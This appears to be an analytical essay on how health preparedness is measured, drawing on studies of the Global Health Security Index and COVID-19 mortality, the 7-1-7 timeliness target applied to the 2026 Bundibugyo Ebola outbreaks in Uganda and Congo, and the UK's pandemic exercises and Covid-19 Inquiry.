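In *The Global Health Security Index*, Boyd, Baker and Wilson describe research they published in 2025 to answer such criticisms. They controlled for corruption and for income, which they put on a logarithmic scale so that a doubling counts the same for a poor country as for a rich one. They used the 2019 scores, which predate the pandemic, and analysed 47 islands separately from 142 non-islands.

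The islands had far lower excess mortality, with an average age-standardised rate of 59 deaths per 100,000 against 193 elsewhere, and their scores had no meaningful relationship with it. Among the non-islands, higher scores went with lower excess mortality. The model explained 48% of the variation across the 128 non-islands it covered, although income and corruption account for some of that.

Boyd and colleagues calculate that a non-island country with 100 excess deaths per 100,000 people could expect 26.7 fewer if its score were ten points higher. The reduction depends on the starting death rate, because they took the cube root of mortality to stop a few extreme countries from dominating the result. By the same formula, a country at the non-island average of 193 would have about 42 fewer. These figures come from comparing different countries, so they don't show what would happen if one country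 raised its score by ten points.

The split between islands and non-islands may explain some of the earlier confusion. Many small islands have few laboratories and low scores, but they could keep the virus out. Grouping them with other countries makes low scores look harmless. Boyd, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Covid-19 control strategies on health and GDP growth outcomes*, found that islands that kept strict border restrictions for longer had lower excess mortality. The GHS Index gave no credit for this ability. Its 2019 edition took points from countries that had restricted trade or travel during earlier outbreaks without international support, although only ten countries lost any.

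"Island" is a loose category here. It includes the United Kingdom, which had a severe epidemic, and excludes South Korea, whose only land border is closed. The relevant factor was presumably a country's ability and willingness to control arrivals, and being an island is only a rough indicator of that.

Boyd and colleagues ran the best-designed study to find evidence that the index predicted deaths. However, they took their mortality figures from the Global Burden of Disease study, which IHME coordinates, so their result is not an independent check on the dataset that Ledesma and colleagues used.

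### Rich and poor countries

Jang and colleagues used only countries with complete monthly death records from 2015 to 2024, so they did not have to rely on modelled estimates of deaths. This left 59 countries, most of them relatively wealthy. They used the International Monetary Fund's classification to divide these into advanced economies, which averaged 57.9 on the GHS Index, and emerging economies, which averaged 47.4.

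Across all 59 countries, higher scores were associated with lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. From 2022 to 2024, the relationship was too weak to matter much. When Jang and colleagues compared countries within each economic group, the relationship was not statistically significant in most years.

A pooled link can weaken like this even if the score has no effect. In the invented example below, three richer countries average 58 points and three poorer ones average 47.

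| Country | Group | Score | Excess deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Richer | 50 | 5% |
| B | Richer | 58 | 5% |
| C | Richer | 66 | 5% |
| D | Poorer | 39 | 15% |
| E | Poorer | 47 | 15% |
| F | Poorer | 55 | 15% |

Within each group, the score makes no difference. Country C scores 16 points higher than country A and has the same mortality. But in a line fitted through all six countries, excess deaths fall by 3.8 percentage points for every ten points of score, and the correlation is −0.64. A health minister in country D who trusted that line might spend heavily to raise the score from 39 to 49, expecting excess deaths to fall from 15% to about 11%. In this example they would stay at 15%, because the difference between the groups comes from something other than the score, such as money, housing or reliable government.

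Separating the islands had the opposite effect and revealed a link that pooling had hidden. Both results show that a correlation across all countries depends on which kinds of countries are in the sample.

Jang and colleagues conclude that preparedness scores work better as markers of a country's general institutional strength than as predictors of deaths among similar countries. Their evidence supports this but doesn't prove that the scores are useless within a group. Dividing 59 countries into groups leaves fewer countries and a narrower range of scores in each comparison, so a modest real effect could easily fail to reach significance. They also used economic development as a stand-in for stable institutions, effective government and health-system conditions, some of which the index itself measures. Comparing only countries that are alike in these respects removes some of the differences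 the index was meant to detect.

Another problem is that their sample largely leaves out the poorest countries, where basic laboratories and clinics might matter most. They also used 2021 scores for deaths that began in 2020, but this may matter less because Ledesma and colleagues got nearly the same results with the 2019 edition.

When Jang and colleagues entered all six categories into one model for 2021, only early detection and the risk environment were significantly associated with lower mortality. The health-system category contributed little. The researchers think medical care could not make up for late detection. This is possible, but the categories are correlated with one another, and Jang and colleagues advise against treating the results as separate effects.

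### Trust and government

Bollyky and colleagues found a link with trust but not with preparedness. They measured trust between people by the share of survey respondents who agreed that "most people can be trusted", and trust in government from two international surveys. Trust between people accounted for 16.5% of the variation in infection rates, and trust in government for 7.4%.

Bollyky and colleagues also estimated what would have happened if every country had had at least as much trust as Denmark, which was at about the 75th percentile. Infections worldwide would have been 40.3% lower with Denmark's trust between people (with a wide uncertainty interval, 24% to 51%) and 12.9% lower with its trust in government. The researchers say that these estimates assume trust caused the difference.

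Trust and low corruption could plausibly have helped by raising vaccination rates and reducing movement. Among upper-middle-income and high-income countries, where vaccines were easier to get, more trusting populations had higher vaccination rates. Less corrupt countries also had larger falls in mobility, measured from smartphone data. But low trust between people is closely correlated with inequality and corruption, and Bollyky and colleagues tested these factors one at a time, so they can't tell which of them mattered. Some of the survey data also date from as late as 2021, so a government may have earned trust by handling the first year well.

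The index's makers had reported something similar in 2021. In *Analysing COVID-19 outcomes in the context of the 2019 Global Health Security*, Rose, Paterra and colleagues measured excess deaths from the day each country found its first case, which removes some of the distortion caused by outbreaks starting at different times. They had data for 128 countries at 100 days and 117 at 500 days. The table gives the estimated change in excess deaths per 100,000 people for some of the features they studied.

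| Difference between countries | After 100 days | After 500 days |
|---|---|---|
| One point less perceived corruption, on a 100-point scale | −1.9 | −3.7 |
| One point less social polarisation | −10.7 | −11.5 (not significant) |
| One percentage point more people over 65 | +3.4 | +5.2 (not significant) |
| Being an island | −51.0 | −120.6 |

Ten points on the corruption scale would therefore correspond to about 37 deaths per 100,000 after 500 days. Greater social cohesion was also associated with fewer deaths, at 1.5 fewer per 100,000 for each point over the same period. That figure is hard to interpret because Rose and colleagues describe the scale as running from 0 to 1, which would mean the most and least cohesive societies possible differed by only 1.5 deaths per 100,000.

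Other results in the same analysis look wrong. Countries that had exercised their response plans had more excess deaths, but nearly three-quarters of all countries scored zero on this indicator, so it could hardly distinguish between them. Countries with a safer political and security environment also had more deaths, with each extra point on that indicator associated with 2.1 more per 100,000 after 500 days. Ledesma and colleagues, some of whom also worked on this analysis, later found a strong relationship in the opposite direction for the same indicator. Rose and colleagues used *The Economist*'s mortality estimates, controlled for corruption and picked 12 indicators by repeatedly dropping the weakest. Any of these choices could have reversed the sign. Rose and colleagues attribute the unexpected results to differences in reporting. Countries with usable excess-mortality figures averaged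 57.9 out of 100 for surveillance, compared with 22.5 for those without.

The evidence for effective government is more consistent than the evidence for trust. In Ledesma and colleagues' income-adjusted results, five more points on government effectiveness were associated with a mortality ratio 0.21 lower, the same as five more points on the whole index. The association was smaller for public confidence in government (0.08), and there was none for trust in medical advice from the government. The index's risk environment category was the only one that stayed linked to lower mortality when Ledesma and colleagues used the WHO's and *The Economist*'s estimates instead. Boyd and colleagues found that this category had the strongest link to mortality among non-islands, and they note that the JEE leaves such factors out.

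The part of the index that best predicted deaths was the part least concerned with epidemics. A country with competent administrators and modest inequality seems to have done better even if its emergency plan was weak. This isn't very helpful to a health minister, who can't order a trustworthy civil service the way they can order a laboratory.

Inequality is another factor that both critics and defenders of the index link to outcomes. In *The Inequality–Pandemic Cycle*, Kavanagh, Stiglitz and colleagues argue that inequality predicted outcomes and that preparedness measures had no association with them. They contrast the United States, whose COVID-19 death rate was more than twice the global average, with lower-ranked countries such as Vietnam, Uruguay, Ethiopia and Norway. Their claim about preparedness is too broad, given the results for non-islands, and the comparison with Ethiopia relies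 on a poor country's weak death records. But in *Flawed data, and hasty Covid-19 conclusions got preparedness wrong* (2026), Matt Boyd, who led the island study and defends the index, also names low inequality as a key factor outside islands.

### Whether a failed prediction discredits a score

After the first studies found that preparedness scores predicted COVID-19 outcomes poorly, an international panel reviewing the pandemic called for a fundamental reassessment of how the world measures preparedness. In *Does it matter that standard preparedness indices did not predict COVID-19 outcomes?*, Stoto, Nelson and Kraemer (2023) reply that the scores have been judged too harshly.

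Some of their objections concern how the scores were tested. Besides the problems of undercounting, they argue that a death toll on one date is too crude a measure of success. A country may do badly in the first wave and well once vaccines arrive, or protect the rich but fail the poor. It may also keep deaths low while causing terrible social and economic harm. Comparing many countries at a single point in time cannot show how each adjusted its policies as new variants appeared.

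Studies of other outcomes and of changes over time can partly answer this objection. Boyd and colleagues cite one that followed 191 countries and linked higher GHS Index scores to smaller falls in childhood vaccination between 2020 and 2022. What a preparedness score measures is closer to a country's ability to keep ordinary clinics running than to its death toll. Boyd and colleagues also examined economic growth during the pandemic, but their model fitted poorly, and they concluded that other factors were responsible.

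Stoto and colleagues mainly argue that the WHO created SPAR and the JEE to hold governments to their obligations and reveal gaps, not to forecast deaths. Good leadership and public trust may matter more in a crisis, but countries cannot hold one another accountable for having them. On this view, the listed capacities are necessary but not sufficient for a good response. Rose and colleagues offer the analogy of a fire alarm, which is worth having even though people may ignore it.

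The analogy explains why a well-equipped country can fail, but not why a badly equipped one can succeed. If the listed capacities were necessary, low scorers would always do badly, yet many low-scoring islands did well. Their success suggests that at least some of the capacities are necessary only after a virus has got in. This is a weaker claim, and it gives border control a larger place in preparedness than the index did.

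The appeal to purpose also has a limit, because donors and ministries use the lists to decide what to fund, which assumes that the items reduce harm. If fire alarms showed no link to deaths across 180 cities, even after adjusting for the age of the buildings, the fire brigade would be right to check whether the alarms worked, but it would not have to conclude that they were pointless.

In 2023, Ledesma and colleagues tested each of the index's six categories separately, adjusting only for income. Their result therefore can't show that technical preparedness helped predict deaths after accounting for good government, or the reverse. Stoto and colleagues find the result somewhat reassuring and take it to show that the index measures both preparedness and social capital, but they wrongly describe the risk environment as having the strongest link to deaths after controlling for the other five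 categories.

For complicated systems, Stoto and colleagues would put less weight on prediction and more on detailed accounts of how responses unfolded. Such accounts can reveal causes that correlations across countries will not, but like other case studies, they are hard to generalize from. Researchers therefore still need to compare many responses, using a measure more closely tied to the response work than the number of deaths.

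## Measuring how fast institutions detect and respond

Some researchers measure the response more directly by using the dates of events in an outbreak, such as the first illness and the first alert. The time between those two comes from a real outbreak, so a government can't improve it just by writing another plan, and an old population doesn't distort it the way it distorts a death toll. The most widely used version is the 7-1-7 target, which the non-profit Resolve to Save Lives proposed in 2021 and dozens of countries and institutions have since adopted.

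### Four dates and three intervals

The 7-1-7 Alliance's *7-1-7 Milestone Dates Reference Guide* (2024) defines the start and end of the seven days for detection, the one day for notification and the seven days for early response. It is written for the officials who record these dates.

- **Emergence** is the day the first linked patient fell ill, if the disease is not normally present in the country. For an endemic disease such as malaria, it is the day cases rose above a set threshold.
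- **Detection** is the day anyone first recorded the event, whether in a clinic's log book, on a laboratory form or in a media-monitoring system. A suspicion is enough.
- **Notification** is the day a public health authority with the job of acting first heard about it. This is usually the district or city health office. Telling the WHO comes later and doesn't count.
- **Completion** is the day responders finished the last of seven early actions.

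The seven actions responders must take are to start an investigation, make an initial risk assessment, confirm the cause in a laboratory, begin proper treatment and infection control in health facilities, begin control measures in the community, start communicating with the public, and set up a coordinating body. Officials can mark an action as not applicable, for example when a low-risk event doesn't need a public warning.

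According to the 7-1-7 Alliance's *Frequently Asked Questions*, Resolve to Save Lives chose the limits by looking at past outbreaks and the incubation periods of common epidemic diseases. In 296 African outbreaks from 2017 to 2019, the median times were eight days to detection and three to notification, so meeting the target requires somewhat better than typical performance. Using the same limits for every disease makes them easy to remember, but a week is long enough for cholera to pass through several people and may be too short for one Ebola patient to infect another person.

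### What a two-week delay costs

If cases double every *d* days, a delay of *t* days multiplies them by 2^(*t*/*d*). With a doubling time of four days, an outbreak that starts with one case has about 3 cases on day 7 and 38 on day 21. Detecting it on day 21 instead of day 7 multiplies the number of cases by 2^(14/4), or about 11.

The work of contact tracing grows with the number of cases. Akem and Oben (2026) calculated in *Operational epidemiology of the early phase of the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease* that responders to an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo had listed 21 contacts for each confirmed case. At that rate, health workers would have to trace about 70 people on day 7 and 800 on day 21.

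How much a delay increases cases depends heavily on the doubling time. If cases double every two weeks, the same two-week delay only doubles them. Real outbreaks also don't grow this smoothly when they are small. Many die out by chance, and in others a single crowded funeral can cause a jump in cases.

### Uganda's outbreak in 2026

Uganda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo both declared outbreaks of Bundibugyo virus disease on 15 May 2026. Bundibugyo is a rare species of Ebola virus with no approved vaccine or treatment. Uganda's first identified patient was a Congolese man who went to a private hospital in Kampala on 11 May and died on 14 May.

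*Early Action Review of Detection, Notification, and Response Timeliness during Cross-Border Bundibugyo* (Kayiwa, Bbuye and colleagues, 2026) traced the earliest border crossing by an infected person to 8 May. On 14 May a community leader alerted Uganda's director general of health services, which counted as both detection and notification. Responders completed the last of the seven actions on 16 May. Uganda therefore took six days to detect the outbreak, less than a day to notify and two days to respond, and it met all three targets.

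The response was quick once the alert came. The health ministry appointed an incident commander within three hours of the laboratory result and told the public the same day. Uganda had dealt with related viruses repeatedly for nearly two decades, and it already had rapid response teams, mobile laboratories, emergency stocks and prepared public messages.

Kayiwa and colleagues got these dates from an early action review, a WHO method in which responders rebuild an outbreak's timeline and look for what slowed or helped them. *7-1-7*, a commentary by WHO staff (Mayigane, Vedrasco and Chungong, 2023), described the method as an emerging idea that would add a faster tool to the reviews the WHO already ran during and after emergencies. The WHO recommends holding an early action review in the first or second week. Uganda waited until the eighth because the ministry didn't want to take staff away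 from the outbreak while cases were still rising. By then the country had confirmed only one new case in three weeks, so the findings came too late to change much of the response.

The 74 participants spent two days in nine groups, each covering one part of the response. They found that clinicians had been slow to suspect Ebola because most patients had fever and stomach symptoms and few were bleeding. Health workers also used several electronic systems that didn't exchange data, and some partner organisations worked outside the official coordination structure. Some of the problems, including patchy monitoring of deaths and poor data-sharing across the border, had already come up in earlier Ugandan reviews that were never published, which suggests that Ugandan officials are better at diagnosing these problems than at fixing them.

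The participants were also judging their own work. About half came from the health ministry and the rest from organisations that support it, and all the teams became co-authors of the paper. Kayiwa and colleagues acknowledge that people may have said what their superiors wanted to hear, although the most senior leaders stayed out of the discussions. The risk of bias is greater for the praise of "strong leadership" than for the dates, some of which were public at the time.

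### Where the clock starts

Uganda's detection time is six days only if counted from when the virus crossed the border. The 7-1-7 Alliance's guide, which uses Ebola as an example, counts from when the first linked patient falls ill. The earliest known symptoms in this outbreak were those of a health worker in the Congolese province of Ituri on 24 April, and counting from then makes Uganda's detection time 20 days.

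That would be unfair to Uganda, whose clinics couldn't have found a patient who was still in another country. A compromise would be to count from the day the first infected person to enter Uganda developed symptoms. Kayiwa and colleagues don't give that date, but Uganda would have met the target only if it was 7 May or later. They report that most of the imported patients had come for specialised medical care, so the first one may well have been ill for several days before crossing the border. Uganda met the target by one day, so a slightly different rule could have meant that it missed.

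Counting from the border crossing is a reasonable way to judge Uganda's own surveillance. Kayiwa and colleagues conclude that Uganda outperformed published benchmarks, but the comparison is poor because the other countries' times were counted from the first symptoms. Uganda also had a head start, since its officials had heard informally about suspected cases in Ituri.

The end of the interval is also debatable. *Timeliness of the outbreak surveillance and response process* (Moussana, Diallo and colleagues, 2026), a WHO study of 83 African outbreaks, counts an outbreak as detected when the first patient arrives at a health facility, even if nobody there recognises the disease. If the man in Kampala was the first patient to reach a facility, Uganda detected its outbreak on 11 May, three days after the border crossing, but then took three days to notify anyone. The total is still six days, but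 under this definition Uganda misses the one-day limit for notification.

### The same virus in Congo

Akem and Oben used official reports to reconstruct the early weeks of the outbreak in Congo. The dates they give allow a rough comparison with the 7-1-7 target, though they didn't score the response against it themselves.

| Milestone | Uganda | Democratic Republic of the Congo |
|---|---|---|
| Emergence | 8 May, border crossing | 24 April, first known symptoms |
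| Detection | 14 May (6 days) | 5 May, community alert on social media (11 days) |
| Notification | 14 May (less than 1 day) | 8 May, official alert to the province (3 days) |
| Laboratory confirmation | 15 May | 15 May |
| Last early action | 16 May (2 days after notification) | No published date |

Congo missed the first two targets. Laboratory confirmation alone then took all seven days allowed for the whole early response. The first tests, for the more common Zaire species of Ebola and for diseases such as malaria and cholera, all came back negative. On 14 May the national laboratory in Kinshasa found signs of a different Ebola virus in 8 of 13 samples. It identified the virus the next day, by which time there were 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths. The government declared an outbreak at once, so most of the delay came before it knew which virus it was dealing with.

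The two outbreaks had very different outcomes. In late July, *Uganda Declares End to Ebola Outbreak* (2026) gave totals of 20 confirmed cases in Uganda and more than 3,200 reported infections in Congo, with over 1,400 deaths. When the WHO also declared Uganda's outbreak over in August, one of its officials said Congo's was still not under control, according to KSL's *WHO says Ebola outbreak in Uganda is over*.

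Uganda's speed does not account for all of this difference. Most of Uganda's patients were infected in Congo, and many turned up in or near the capital after officials had some warning. In Ituri the virus spread through mining areas with armed violence, displaced people and little trust in the authorities. On 21 May people set fire to two treatment tents at a hospital there while six patients were receiving care.

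Uganda's 20 patients are known to have infected only five people inside the country, an average of 0.25 each. An outbreak needs an average of at least one to sustain itself. This is good evidence that Uganda contained the virus, but weaker evidence that detecting it in six days was the reason. Kayiwa and colleagues mainly credit the public awareness campaigns, contact tracing, monitoring of deaths and border screening that followed detection.

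### How often countries meet the target

*Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response to public* (Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues, 2023) applied the target to 41 health events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda between 2018 and 2022. The 7-1-7 Alliance's *From 18 countries to yours* (2025) covers 148 outbreaks in Africa, Southeast Asia and the Americas. The largest of these studies, *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response*, includes every event that met Thailand's criteria for a national health threat from January 2024 to June 2025.

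| Events | Detected in time | Notified in time | Responded in time | Met all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 in five countries | 54% | 71% | 49% | 27% |
| 148 in 18 countries | 62% | 75% | 47% | 28% |
| 1,435 in Thailand | 85% | 73% | 83% | 50% |

The last column looks worse than the others partly because it counts only events that met all three targets. A country that met each target in 80% of events would meet all three in only 51% (0.8³) if the stages were independent. By the same calculation, the five countries would have met all three in about 19% of events, but they did so in 27%. Events that met one target were therefore more likely to meet the others, perhaps because some diseases and districts get more attention.

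Thailand's better results may partly reflect the kinds of events it counted, so they don't prove that its health system is twice as good. Only 15% of its events involved diseases it classes as dangerous, and the median event was detected on the day it emerged. In the five-country study, officials chose events that represented their main risks and had usable records, so a random sample might have produced different results.

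Results depend heavily on the mix of diseases. Bochner and colleagues found that 6 of 11 outbreaks of viral haemorrhagic fevers, the group that includes Ebola and Lassa fever, met the full target. None of the 10 outbreaks of vaccine-preventable diseases met it, and neither did the 5 caused by contaminated food or water. A country with a lot of measles will therefore tend to look slower than one with a lot of Lassa fever, even if its health service is equally good.

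Newer data show the same pattern. The 7-1-7 Alliance's *7-1-7 data insights* (2026) compares 109 outbreaks of vaccine-preventable diseases with 484 other outbreaks. Health authorities completed the early response on time in 39% of the vaccine-preventable outbreaks and 60% of the others. Countries often leave measles and similar diseases to their routine vaccination programmes, which may not have emergency funds or a team ready to respond. These delays could allow cases that an existing vaccine would have prevented. Modelling by the Burnet Institute, an Australian research organisation, suggests that starting vaccination 15 days into a cholera outbreak would prevent about 80% of cases compared with current delays.

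The target has been most useful for finding faults like these. Across the 148 outbreaks, the most common faults were a lack of money and other resources to start the response, health workers not suspecting the disease, and slow laboratory confirmation. Bochner and colleagues also found faults that the WHO's Joint External Evaluation (JEE) has no indicator for. A health ministry can act on these findings even if its percentages aren't comparable with other countries'.

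### Missing dates and missing outbreaks

All these percentages leave out events with poor records. Impouma, Roelens and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Timeliness of Outbreak Response in the World Health Organization African Region*, could calculate a detection time for only 184 of their 296 outbreaks. In Uganda, *An analysis of One Health timeliness metrics across multisectoral public health emergencies* found complete documentation for 82 of 129 events. Badly run responses are probably more likely to have incomplete records, so the percentages may make countries look faster than they are.

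Filling in missing dates can have the same effect. When Bochner and colleagues had no date for one of the seven actions, they used the latest date they had. This made the response look faster than it was if the missing action came last, and could never make it look slower.

Even complete records can contain uncertain dates, because officials often work them out long after the event. People remember the early days least reliably, because they did not know then that the dates would matter. They may also remember in their own favour, recalling that they suspected the disease sooner than they did. The figures vary for Uganda's 2022 outbreak of Sudan virus, another relative of Ebola. Lamorde (2023), in a presentation on the target, gave a detection time of 46 days, but the dates on the same slide, 5 August and 17 September, are 43 days apart. Other researchers date the first symptoms to 8 August.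 Uganda missed the target by over a month whichever date is right, but an error of three days would have mattered in 2026.

A more basic problem is that outbreaks nobody detects fail the seven-day target but never enter the data. A country that improves its surveillance may start finding small outbreaks it used to miss, some of them weeks late, so its percentage of outbreaks that meet the target could fall. Donors who reward countries for a high percentage would then be discouraging the better surveillance they want.

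Reporting is also often voluntary. The 7-1-7 Alliance's *7-1-7 Global Data Dashboard* contains anonymised records that more than 30 countries chose to share. Anonymity probably makes officials more willing to admit delays, but it prevents outsiders from checking a country's dates or holding its government to account for the delays.

### Whether faster responses mean smaller outbreaks

Like a preparedness score, a response time is a useful target only if it is related to harm. The most direct test of this is *Association between timeliness of detection, notification and response and the magnitude, severity* (2025), which covers 84 outbreaks in Uganda from 2017 to 2022. Late detection was associated with more cases, more deaths and longer outbreaks, but slow notification was associated with fewer cases and deaths. The time to the initial response was not significantly associated with any of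 these outcomes.

Slow notification is unlikely to save lives, even though large outbreaks tend to have shorter notification times. The researchers' explanation is reverse causation, meaning that the size of an outbreak affects how fast people report it. If four nurses die in a week, someone telephones the ministry that day, but news of three children with a mild rash may wait for the weekly report.

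If officials respond fastest to the most dangerous outbreaks, that could also hide a real benefit from speed, because those outbreaks could still have the most deaths even if responding quickly saved lives. The study can't distinguish this explanation from two other possibilities, that starting seven actions a few days sooner makes little difference or that 84 outbreaks are too few to detect the difference it makes.

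Reverse causation should also affect detection, since a large outbreak is easier to notice than a small one. This would link late detection to fewer cases, but the study found the opposite, so the real benefit of early detection could be larger than it appears. Other biases make the benefit look larger than it is. Investigators usually search harder for the origin of a large outbreak, and the further back they trace it, the longer the measured detection time. Remote districts with few clinics may both detect outbreaks late and treat patients badly.

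Undetected outbreaks can also exaggerate the benefit of fast detection. Suppose two districts each have ten outbreaks, eight of which die out after three cases. The first district detects all ten quickly and holds the other two to 40 cases each, for an average of 10.4. The second has weak surveillance, so it misses the eight small outbreaks and finds the other two late, and they reach 60 cases each. Its records show an average of 60, nearly six times the first district's. Its true average is 14.4, only about 40% higher than the first district's.

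The 7-1-7 Alliance's *Resource Library* lists the Alliance and Resolve to Save Lives among the organisations that co-wrote the study with Ugandan partners. Both promote the target, so they have a stake in the result. To its credit, the study reports two findings that don't help the case for the target. But it explains away the unfavourable result for notification and takes the favourable one for detection at face value. It concludes that the findings reinforce the value of the whole target, although they support at most one of its three parts.

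The evidence from Ebola and related viruses is also less clear than it first appeared. Ugwu, Ugwu and colleagues (2026), in *The geography of waiting*, compared four outbreaks and found that those recognised soonest were the smallest, but warned that four were too few to establish a relationship. The table adds Congo's 2026 outbreak to their figures.

| Outbreak | Approximate days until official recognition | Cases |
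|---|---|---|
| Rwanda, Marburg virus, 2024 | 19 | 66 |
| Congo, Bundibugyo virus, 2026 | 21 | More than 3,200 by late July |
| Congo, Ebola virus, 2025 | 25 | 64 |
| Uganda, Sudan virus, 2022 | 43 | 164 |
| West Africa, Ebola virus, 2013–2016 | 85 | 28,616 |

The 2026 outbreak does not fit this pattern, because it was recognised about as quickly as the two smallest but became far larger. Responders had no approved vaccine for it and were working in a conflict zone, so early recognition may have helped less.

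The 21 days may also be wrong. Akem and Oben cite modelling by Imperial College London that put the true number of cases in Congo at roughly 400 to 800 by 17 May. Growing from one case on 24 April to 400 in 23 days would require cases to double about every 2.7 days. Even the confirmed count doubled more slowly, every 3.4 days, and part of its growth came from more testing. The virus had probably been spreading for some time before the first known symptoms. If so, the pattern may still hold, but only because the official starting date was far too late.

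The case for early detection is still fairly strong, because it doesn't depend only on these correlations. Nobody can isolate patients or trace contacts in an outbreak they don't know about, and the doubling calculation shows how quickly that work can grow. The data don't yet allow a reliable estimate of how many cases each day of earlier detection prevents.

### What speed leaves out

Several of the seven actions count as complete as soon as someone begins them. Under the 7-1-7 Alliance's guide, a ministry can record infection control in health facilities as complete on the day it starts training staff, and coordination on the day it drafts an action plan. Announcing an outbreak completes the public communication action, whether or not people hear the announcement, believe it or know what to do next.

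Congo's outbreak shows what these dates can miss. In early inspections, one health centre scored 7% for infection control and the main hospital in Mongbwalu scored 34%. On 27 May the laboratory in Ituri tested only 3 of the 73 samples it received that day. Ministry officials could have recorded both infection control and laboratory confirmation as complete by then. The dates also cover only the early response, and this outbreak was still growing months later.

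The target also doesn't penalize false alarms. A clinic that reported every fever as suspected Ebola would have excellent detection times and would soon exhaust the district's investigators. In Congo on 27 May, investigators looked into 98 alerts and judged 51 to be consistent with Ebola. Checking the other 47 seems reasonable when the aim is to catch a lethal virus, but how many false alarms are acceptable depends on the disease and the number of investigators. False alarms will matter more as health agencies adopt AI tools that scan for outbreaks, since these can produce alerts much faster than people can check them.

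A fast response can also be the wrong one, as it was for the operators at Three Mile Island. If a ministry closes a border in two days when it should have sent protective equipment to hospitals, the closure still counts as a timely control measure when only dates are recorded. Dates are therefore most informative when combined with a measure of quality, such as the share of contacts whom health workers followed up or the share of samples tested within a day.

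Other hazards need different time limits. PreventionWeb's *National health emergency alert and response framework* builds on the 7-1-7 target and adds timelines for disasters as well as outbreaks. People notice an earthquake immediately, and rescuers need to start digging survivors out much sooner than seven days later. For a slow drought or an AI system that has been failing unnoticed, officials may need more than the seven days allowed for detection just to agree on when the emergency began.

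## What exercises and inquiries reveal about decisions

The dates on which officials acted don't show what they knew, which options they considered or why they waited, and preparedness scores reveal little about this either. To study decisions, governments rehearse them in exercises, hold after-action reviews in which responders go over what they did, and set up public inquiries that can demand documents and question ministers under oath. The United Kingdom has used all three for pandemics, and its Covid-19 Inquiry has published enough internal papers for outsiders to check one against another.

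### Exercises

In an exercise, officials respond to an invented emergency while the organisers feed them news and watch what they do. The organisers know exactly what each participant knew and when, which is almost impossible to reconstruct after a real crisis.

Public Health England's *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2020) covers a three-day exercise held in October 2016. The scenario was the seventh week of an influenza pandemic affecting up to half the population and causing 200,000 to 400,000 excess deaths. The exercise involved more than 950 people from 13 government departments, the health service, local emergency partnerships and six prisons. It was built around four simulated meetings of COBR, the government's crisis committee.

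According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report*, Exercise Cygnus showed that hospitals, social care and the services that handle the dead could not expand enough. Organisations had planned separately, and participants relied on their memories of the 2009 swine flu pandemic instead of opening the plans. An index that awards points for having a plan would not detect that last problem. The exercise report concluded that the country's preparedness was "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic".

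The script limited what Cygnus could reveal. The exercise began in week seven of the scripted outbreak, so participants had no chance to practise stopping the virus early. The Inquiry found that no exercise in any of the four nations had tested mass testing, mass contact tracing, compulsory distancing or lockdown. Only 8 of the 42 local partnerships took part in Cygnus. Two experts who reviewed a sample of 12 exercises found no mention of the needs of vulnerable people.

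Exercise Alice, a smaller exercise held in February 2016, covered decisions closer to those of 2020. Participants dealt with an outbreak of MERS, a deadly coronavirus disease, that grew from 3 patients to 50 confirmed cases with 650 possible contacts. They discussed quarantine and asked about South Korea, where the authorities had quarantined about 17,000 people the year before. The exercise produced 12 actions, including a test that laboratories could scale up, a briefing paper on South Korea and a comparison of quarantine with self-isolation. The Department of Health didn't assign the actions to anyone. Its officials also didn't consider Alice and Cygnus together and ask how they would stop a new disease that spread as widely as influenza.

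Officials probably also hesitate less in exercises than in real crises, because closing every school in a simulation has no real consequences and the minister faces no criticism in the press. Exercises are therefore better for finding missing plans and equipment than for predicting how long a cabinet will debate a decision.

### After-action reviews

An after-action review covers decisions made when the stakes were real, but the people who made them often supply most of the evidence. As with Uganda's early action review, they may misremember or protect themselves. The result also depends on how severe the emergency was.

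In her 2010 review, Deirdre Hine called the British response to swine flu "proportionate and effective" but warned that a more severe pandemic would probably have overwhelmed public health staff sooner. The Inquiry concluded that the mild pandemic had given the four governments a false sense of security. The warning was easier to forget than the favourable verdict, and no deaths from overwhelmed services had forced anyone to act on it.

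Internal reviews are at least quick. In September 2020, the health department acknowledged in a "lessons learned" report that understanding Asian countries' responses better might have helped it start building testing systems earlier. A briefing paper on South Korea, recommended after Exercise Alice in 2016, was still unfinished when the pandemic began.

### Public inquiries

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry published its report on preparedness in July 2024 and its report on political decisions in November 2025, more than five years after the first lockdown. The extra time allowed the Inquiry to compare ministers' testimony with what they and their officials had written during the pandemic.

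The UK Covid-19 Inquiry could compare four governments facing the same virus. Its *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* credits Scotland's quick, strict local measures in autumn 2020 with slowing the growth in cases and avoiding a nationwide lockdown. The other three governments acted too late or too weakly. Four neighbouring nations are a small sample, but comparing them is more informative than judging England alone, because it shows that another choice was politically possible at the time.

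Hindsight is harder to deal with, because an inquiry can judge a decision by facts that weren't known when it was made. Hugh Pym, the BBC's health editor, reported the Inquiry's finding that containment had failed by 12 March 2020, although scientific advisers did not recommend a change because they didn't know how widely the virus had spread. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, did not want the UK to be the first country to abandon containment. The Inquiry called this the wrong approach "given the extent of the spread", which the advisers didn't know. The stronger criticism is that the UK had too little testing and surveillance to measure the spread, which is a failure of detection more than of judgement.

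Witnesses also have reputations to protect. Matt Hancock, the health secretary when the pandemic began, told the Inquiry that Public Health England had refused to use private laboratories even though a huge expansion of testing was obviously necessary. Duncan Selbie, who ran the agency, said that mass testing had never been its job. Both accounts may be sincere, and together they suggest that nobody was clearly responsible for mass testing. Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's former adviser, accused the Inquiry of cover-ups and rewriting history.

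### How late the decisions were

An inquiry can use its chronology to measure decision delay, the number of days between a starting point and the action. The dates below come from the Inquiry's summary.

| Decision | Starting point | Action | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| First UK lockdown | 13 March 2020: cases clearly several times higher than estimated | 23 March | 10 days |
| First UK lockdown | 16 March: roughly when the Inquiry says it should have begun | 23 March | 7 days |
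| Wales's two-week "firebreak" | 5 October: advice that further restrictions were needed | 23 October | 18 days |
| England's second lockdown | Late September or early October: when a short lockdown might have prevented it | 5 November | About 4 to 6 weeks |

The Welsh figure is the most straightforward because the advice it starts from and the action it ends with both have known dates. The figure for England's second lockdown depends most on hindsight because it starts from a judgement about what would have worked.

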